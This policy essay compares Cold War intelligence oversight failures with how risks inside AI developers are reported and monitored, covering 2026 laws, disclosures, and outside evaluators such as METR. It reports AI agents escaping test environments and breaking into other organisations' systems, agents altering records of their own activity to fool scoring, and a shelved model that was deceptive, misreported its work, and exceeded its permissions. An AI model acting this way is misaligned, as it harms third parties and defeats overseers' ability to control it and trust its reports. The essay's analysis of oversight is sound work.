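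Two Israeli inquiries reported in May 1987, one of them by a parliamentary subcommittee under Abba Eban, a former foreign minister. *The Eban Report on the Issue of Jonathan Pollard* (Knesset Defense and Foreign Affairs Committee, 1987) found that Lakam had recruited Pollard without asking any minister. The subcommittee rejected the government's description of the operation as "rogue", because civil servants had carried it out with state money. The Defence Ministry had a committee to supervise Lakam, but this supervision "did not in fact exist".

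| Official | Position | What the subcommittee found or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Menachem Meron | Director general of the Defence Ministry and head of the supervising committee | He controlled only administrative matters |
| Moshe Arens | Defence minister until September 1984 | He said that nobody had briefed him on Lakam and that the war in Lebanon had occupied him; Eitan said his reports should have alerted him |
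| Yitzhak Rabin | Defence minister for the next 14 months | He had time to notice that unusually sensitive material was arriving more often |
| Moshe Levy | Chief of staff of the armed forces | He did not get the defence minister's approval for Sella to help Lakam |

The government's own two-man commission reached a similar view. Its *Report of an Investigation Commission on the Pollard Case* (1987, Jewish Virtual Library) found that the ministry's oversight was very incomplete and that nobody had periodically reassessed Lakam's targets or methods. The commission agreed with the decision to close the unit.

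Both inquiries kept most of their evidence secret, and the witnesses disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *New Doubts Cast on Israel's Pollard Story* (1987) reported that Eitan thought his mandate covered the operation and said he had told Meron about it. Rabin reportedly testified that he had received some of the stolen secrets but that nobody had told him where they came from. Subcommittee member David Magen dissented in Eitan's favour. He wrote that Eitan had set out the risks in a detailed document, and that an eye injury had kept Eitan from ensuring that his staff followed his instructions to end the relationship. Those instructions are hard to reconcile with Pollard's account, in which Eitan spoke in the summer of 1985 of continuing for ten years.

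### Disputes over territory or weak supervision

Lakam lasted almost thirty years, far longer than the CIA group kept its operating authority. Separation probably helped, because Lakam had a ministry that wanted its intelligence and did not need a rival division's permission. But it also meant that fewer people could object. When the CIA group approached one Soviet researcher, two divisions complained at once and Karamessines was asking questions within about two months. Lakam ran an agent inside the intelligence service of Israel's closest ally for 17 months, and the ministers responsible did not ask where the documents came from.

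But separation explains only part of this failure. The subcommittee heard an argument that in some operations intelligence officers should not tell ministers about their sources or ask permission to recruit sensitive ones, which would leave ministers unable to supervise or stop the work. An officer in a large general service could hold the same view. According to JTA's *Inner Cabinet Adopts Report Blaming Entire Cabinet for Pollard Affair*, Eban said that ministers had also chosen not to ask because they trusted Eitan. Some members blamed Eitan's second job as the prime minister's adviser on terrorism, which meant he answered to two authorities. But by Magen's account, Eitan lost that job around the end of 1984, before most of the documents arrived.

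The divisions that watched the CIA group were poor supervisors too. They quickly noticed operations on their territory, but they had their own programmes to protect and little interest in whether the group was learning anything useful. A scientific unit needs a supervisor who does not compete with it and has time to examine its work. The Israeli Defence Ministry could have provided one without moving Lakam into the Mossad. If the minister had asked every few months which foreign sources Lakam was running and where they worked, Eitan would have had to disclose Pollard or lie.

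## What general reporting reveals about risk inside AI developers

Israel's defence minister could have questioned Lakam's officers because they worked for him, but the people who know most about technical risk in AI work for private companies. Technical risk here means danger from what a developer's models can do, how they behave, or how well the company contains and secures them. Officials and the public learn about this risk mainly through five general channels, which also carry many other kinds of news. None of these channels needs a specialist looking for a particular danger, so what officials and the public learn depends heavily on who decides what is worth reporting.

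| Channel | Who decides | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The company, when it writes the framework | Everyone, except for redacted passages |
| Mandatory incident report | The company, by comparing the event with a legal definition | A state office |
| Whistleblower | An employee, who also has a job to lose | A manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
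| Voluntary disclosure | The company's leaders | Everyone, when the company chooses |
| Press | Someone who talks to a reporter, then an editor | Everyone |

The company decides in three of the five. This issue didn't arise in the CIA's dispute, because nobody expected Soviet laboratories to report on themselves. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California uses a version of this arrangement because governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules. The state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check. Two contributors to that study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

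### The rules in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders cannot always tell whom the law covers, because companies do not have to publish their training figures. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to be above the training threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer.

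A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do if so. It must follow the framework and justify any material change within 30 days. But the company chooses its own danger thresholds, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement then depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter federal rules, but nothing in the law contradicts its complaint. Frameworks do let outsiders notice when a company weakens its commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind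 and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if certain dangers approached.

#### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or takes them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
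- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Only deception is reportable before the harm occurs.

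The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

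Nobody outside government can say how many reports California has received, because the public cannot obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the office will give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information. A low total in that report could mean that little went wrong, that few events met the definition, or that companies did not notice events that did.

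New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York and California now share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also asks for the same four items in an incident report as California, according to IRMI.

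The 72-hour deadline is less strict than it sounds. According to a memo by Hochul, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. On that reading, a company could spend three weeks deciding and still report on time. Under the original bill, they began once the company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The bill also defined incidents more broadly. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, its definition included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request.

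#### Who can speak up

California protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, including a company's failure to report an incident. It also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on what the company has done, and update the board every quarter.

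The Institute for Law & AI points out several gaps in California's whistleblower protections. Contractors and outside evaluators aren't covered, although AI companies often use contractors to test models for safety. California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit would worry such a company more, because a dismissed employee can seek damages and the burden of proof shifts to the employer. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but New York's general employment law is already broader than California's and protects people who warn of a danger to the public.

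### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates come from the companies' own reports, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

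| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's earliest incidents occur, and nobody notices |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, but the leaders handling it are unaware of the wider problem |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
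| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to trace the break-in to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its past tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic contacts the three affected organisations and reaches two |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |

One OpenAI team saw a warning sign about eight weeks before the company told anyone outside, so the date on which OpenAI knew depends on whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* counts ten days between the attack and Hugging Face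 learning who was responsible. OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded faster to the early signals. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, but the law does not specify whether one team's knowledge counts as discovery. A company whose teams do not share information could therefore argue in good faith for reporting late.

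Anthropic's delay came before anyone there knew about the problem. Once it began looking, it took a week to find the incidents, contact the victims and publish. It would easily have met a 15-day deadline, even though the earliest events were three months old. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. It started the review because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. OpenAI had been able to connect its own alert with a break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

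These are the companies' own accounts, and each had reasons to present itself well. OpenAI also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research study how its agents had behaved. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem.

#### Why California did not require a report

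At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and nobody has suggested damage close to $1 billion.

The rule on deception is harder to apply. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood found some agents had altered records of their own activity. This might count as deceiving the developer. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skill, although KQED describes the law as excluding this kind of evaluation. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's scoring system, and the law would have required a report only if catastrophic risk was also materially higher. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this was reportable, and under the statute the developer applies the definition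 before the state sees anything.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The attorney general announced an investigation of the OpenAI case. OpenAI had opposed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but now asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not cover what the OpenAI team saw in May, before any outsider had been harmed.

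#### What the European Commission did

European officials heard about the incidents sooner. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, the Commission sent formal requests for more information, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

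On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, which might exempt internal tests, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during that research. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission had early notice, but more than four months later it had still not opened a formal case. Private notice also did not help other developers, who could check their own tests only once the news was public.

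### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

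SB 53 would probably not have revealed this safety problem to the public, which learned of it from the press. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but not when it keeps the model inside the company. The confidential summaries for the state cover only catastrophic risk, so they might not include a tendency to misreport finished work.

Jain said that Astra had done worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the story did not identify them. Without the names and scores, an outside scientist cannot tell whether Astra was slightly or much worse, or whether the model already on sale had a milder form of the same fault. The on-the-record explanation came from an OpenAI executive and reflected well on the company, which had given up a launch for the sake of safety. Reporters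 may find it much harder to learn about a model that a company has decided to release despite a bad result.

### The dismissal of three researchers

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal again reported the news first, and the two sides gave very different accounts.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused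 him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that staff would now conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company said there had been a further breach of trust, which the researchers' statements had not mentioned, but did not say what it was.

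Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and it might stop admitting evaluators if its staff shared too much with them. But OpenAI made a serious accusation without publishing the facts that would support it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Journal's first report did not connect the dismissals with the METR investigation; that connection comes from Korbak.

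SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with METR. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. METR, a private nonprofit, would not qualify, and neither would a newspaper. Korbak's internal warnings might be covered if he made them to a manager and they concerned a catastrophic risk. To use the law, he would have to bring a case and argue about why he lost his job.

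### Where the information is lost

The CIA's inspectors of 1952 would have recognised most of the ways a warning can disappear inside an AI developer. The 2026 cases give some idea of which ways matter most, although they include only those that eventually became known.

The narrow legal definition has had the most attention. It kept the Hugging Face break-in out of California's mandatory reporting channel, but the public still learned of the break-in because the victim and then OpenAI disclosed it. A broader definition would help most when a company knows about a serious event and would prefer not to disclose it. It would also send more reports to an office that may struggle to sort them. A spokesperson for that office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

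Failure to recognise a warning did more harm in these cases. A better definition would not have made Anthropic report in April, because its staff did not know anything had happened. At OpenAI, somebody saw a warning in May, but it did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. The CIA's analysts had missed findings in Soviet journals in much the same way.

Fear of dismissal is harder to measure, since an employee who decides to keep quiet leaves no record. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about their firing had discouraged open disagreement. They were not neutral, but even staff who did not know who was right could become more cautious after seeing three people who worked with outside safety groups, or were prominent in safety debates, lose their jobs in a single week. Senior researchers can find other work easily, so the effect may be stronger on junior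 staff, and on contractors, whom California's law does not protect at all.

There is little evidence yet on whether officials can understand the reports they receive, because the reports are secret. The Institute for Law & AI argues that both the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general need specialist help to evaluate them. It adds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. A short, plain statement is easy for an official to read but may leave out facts a specialist would ask about, such as how long the activity went on before anyone noticed. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

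### The case for general channels

These channels use few public resources because companies do most of the work. If a government inspector had spent ten minutes on each of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, the review would have taken about 23,500 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person. An inspector would use software, as companies do, but would still need access to the records and someone to explain them.

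General channels also let an employee in any department report a breach of the law, whether it concerns biological weapons, stolen weights or a misleading public statement. A specialist hired to study one of these would be less likely to notice the others. The Soviet Russia Division made much the same point about well-placed agents.

The greatest advantage of general reporting is that nobody has to predict the problem. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, but its most important finding was how they behaved when they were supposed to stay inside a test. Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its own systems, as a bank or a hospital might, without having set out to study OpenAI's models. Once that case was public, Anthropic looked for similar ones, and Meta later disclosed incidents of its own. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an earlier case that the company had not disclosed, in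 which agents had taken over a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

This chain of discoveries depended on luck and on a few people's willingness to look, which makes the companies hard to compare. KQED's July report on the Hugging Face case noted that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had disclosed no similar events, but that this did not show there had been none. Anthropic had to admit to three incidents because it had checked its records, so a developer with nothing to admit may not have checked.

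## Specialist monitors for AI developers

Anthropic found its three incidents in July 2026 because its staff finally went back through the test records. A specialist monitor would make such reviews part of someone's regular job. Governments, nonprofits and the developers themselves have set up several kinds of monitor since 2023, which differ mainly in what they may examine and who reads their findings.

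Proposals for monitoring AI developers came before most of the institutions that do it. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems themselves. Otherwise officials would know much less than the companies they were supposed to regulate. Much of this measurement could use public material, such as research papers and benchmark results, but that material reveals little about unreleased models. In 2024 Akash Wasil and co-authors proposed that officials regularly interview developers' staff, using prepared questions and follow-ups. Interviewers can ask researchers what they expect to see next year, which tests of existing models don't measure.

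### Government testing bodies

Britain set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It is part of the science ministry and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It has no statutory power to demand a model or enter a company's premises, so it tests what developers agree to share, often before release. Its staff assess whether a model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it might evade human control. The developer and the government see the results, while the public sees only what the institute publishes. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported in October 2025 that the institute's new interim director was Adam Beaumont, the former AI chief of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

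The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute, inside the government's standards agency, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It too relies on voluntary agreements, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. It mostly examines cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it also evaluates foreign models. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* still listed formal authorisation of the center among the measures Congress should pass. Without a statute, a later administration can easily shrink the center or change its task.

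The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can appoint independent experts and require access through a software interface or to the source code. Confidentiality rules limit how much of this the public will see. The Commission still needs people who can do the testing, and it gets some technical help from METR, a nonprofit that also evaluates models for the companies. METR lists both the European AI Office and the British institute among the bodies it works with.

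### Two evaluations from the inside

METR carried out two assessments in 2026 that went well beyond testing a finished model. The first ran from mid-February to mid-March and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

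For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected the second conclusion to weaken within months.

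METR openly described the limits it accepted in return for this access. Any company could have left the pilot without the public knowing, and all four could remove or disguise private information. METR drew attention to a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These limits do not undermine the overall conclusion, since METR says the companies removed nothing important to that conclusion beyond what it flagged. But they make the report a poor guide to which company is the most careless, which a regulator would want to know.

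In a progress report that June, METR argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising for this kind of risk than testing a single model at release. By the time a model is released, the company's agents may already have been working on its own systems for months. Testing at release would also have missed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release.

In the second assessment, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews.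 Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's time.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, it got a factor of 1.4.

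METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 10 points of progress a year and the new pace is 20, AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10 points. AI would account for 2.4 extra points if the new pace were 13, and 16 if it were 30. How worried anyone should be about AI improving itself therefore depends heavily on the new pace, which is uncertain.

Anthropic's staff gave a far more dramatic picture. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Wasil's interviews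 would have the same problem. Staff can reliably tell an interviewer whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, but their estimates of how fast the field is moving need checking against records.

Readers can check little of the published assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious reason, but a company with something to hide would also give it. A government reader cleared to see the full version could tell whether the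 removals were justified without making the evidence public.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every leading developer give a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The team would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company did what it claimed, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

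Agreeing on the terms was harder. Reuters learned that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove material in narrow categories, and METR can complain publicly about a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

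Customer data, privileged legal advice and the architecture of the models remain closed to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. But if a new design made a model's reasoning harder for people to read, the evaluators would want to know about it before Anthropic had decided that the stakes were high enough.

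Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and says they should hold no shares in the developer. But Anthropic chose the evaluators, which is the weak point. METR accepts donations but no payment for this work, so Anthropic cannot threaten its income directly. METR does need access, however, and losing access to one leading developer would hurt METR more than losing METR would hurt the developer.

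Another complaint is that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expected the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell is right that six people cannot read everything, but a small team can answer a few well-chosen questions. Fewer than three people produced the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. The danger is that outsiders will take the team's silence on everything else as reassurance.

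### Making it compulsory

So far the American arrangements depend on the companies' consent. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for developers to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external evaluator, and a committee of the company's own board to receive the reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set up a government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing.

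Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. A developer cannot quietly withdraw from a statutory audit partway through. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework could pass a company whose framework was weak.

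Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes putting more of the system into federal law. It lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules that tie the pace of development to safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the mandatory tests, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. If a model passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, its training or use could be blocked.

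Only somebody inside the company, such as a resident evaluator with access to internal systems, could easily enforce the waiting period. An outside tester first sees a model when the developer hands it over, and cannot tell when training finished or what researchers did with the model that evening. Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticized the September essay, arguing that the industry should not police itself and that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares. This objection is weaker against a law with government testers than against a voluntary scheme. It still applies to the details of the law, because the companies know far more than legislators about which thresholds would be easy to meet.

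The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports all this, with misgivings. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks who would audit the risk reports and who would decide whether they were good enough. He suspects that a determined company could game any requirement. As evidence, he cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate safety policy of its own. He also thinks the developers have not given their evaluators the full access they promised.

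The designs compare as follows. Illinois is missing because nobody has yet carried out an audit there.

| Monitor | Basis | Access | Who reads the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American testing bodies | Voluntary agreements | Models the developer shares, often before release | The government and the developer |
| European AI Office | The EU's AI Act | Documents, models and source code it can demand | The Commission |
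| METR's four-company pilot | Agreement with each company | Internal models and the records each company supplied | METR; each company saw a private report about itself |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic | Most internal systems, except architecture, customer data and legal advice | METR and Anthropic |
| Evaluators under Amodei's proposal | Federal law | Roughly what an employee can see | Depends on the statute |

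### Developers abroad

A government cannot put an evaluator inside a foreign company that refuses one, but it can test the company's models without permission if their weights are published. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation released an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that they performed worse than American models and were easier to hijack with malicious instructions. The European Commission can also use its powers on a Chinese model that a company offers in the EU. Neither option lets a government examine a model that the developer hasn't released, or find out whether the developer's agents have ever escaped a test environment. To learn about these, a government needs human sources or intercepted communications.

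The national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 was mainly about protecting American developers. It directed officials to review intelligence priorities so that agencies would better identify foreign threats to the American AI industry, including its chip suppliers. It also divided up the testing of American models, with the AI Safety Institute as the main contact for developers, the National Security Agency testing for cyber threats in classified settings, and the Department of Energy covering nuclear risks. The memorandum treated Chinese laboratories chiefly as a source of espionage, so an agency could have followed it closely without learning whether a Chinese developer was about to lose control of a model.

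The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to that question. It asked the intelligence agencies to prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects with national security implications, working with the Department of Energy, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two White House offices. The published plan created no specialist collectors. It gave general collectors a priority and some scientific partners, much as Bissell did in 1961 with little result. Because the priorities and staffing are secret, nobody outside government can say whether the comparison holds.

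By late 2026 Washington was also seeking some of the information directly from China. Amodei's November essay refers to White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could carry an urgent warning faster than a spy could, but each government would decide what to report, and China might not know about an incident its own developers had missed or concealed. A few scientists who could judge whether a Chinese report was plausible would make the hotline more useful.

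### What the older disputes suggest

Anthropic compares its resident evaluators with bank examiners. Neither Anthropic nor METR compares them with the CIA's scientific officers, and that comparison is looser. But the two cases share some practical problems, and how the CIA's case ended is already known.

#### Experts who leave for industry

The CIA's scientific unit struggled to hire and keep scientists, and AI monitors need people who are even more expensive to hire. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. People also move from AI companies to monitors. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

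Departures may do less damage here than they did at the CIA, because an evaluator can pass tests and notes to a colleague more easily than a long acquaintance with a foreign scientist. The greater risk is that an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company will go easy on it. Anthropic's rule against holding shares does not address this risk, and a ban on joining a developer for a year or two after evaluating it would make recruitment even harder. METR's arrangement may be a partial answer, since its evaluators can stay in the field, publish and work with different developers without joining any of them.

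#### Who has the last word

Anthropic and METR have written down more about who decides what than Helms did for the CIA's scientific unit. The categories of material that Anthropic can remove were set in advance, and METR is allowed to object publicly.

METR cannot overrule Anthropic. If the two disagree about whether a paragraph reveals a trade secret or only an embarrassing failure, the paragraph stays out and the public learns that they disagreed. CNA reports that information companies regard as crucial property is sometimes also relevant to a model's risks, so these disagreements are likely to arise over the findings that matter most. A regulator with the right to read the removed passage could settle the dispute, but the United States has no such regulator.

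An evaluator who sees an alarming result can tell a manager and perhaps write about it some weeks later. Amodei's proposed law would make it possible to block a training run, but somebody would still have to decide how quickly an evaluator's warning must reach the official who can use that power.

#### Questions fixed in advance

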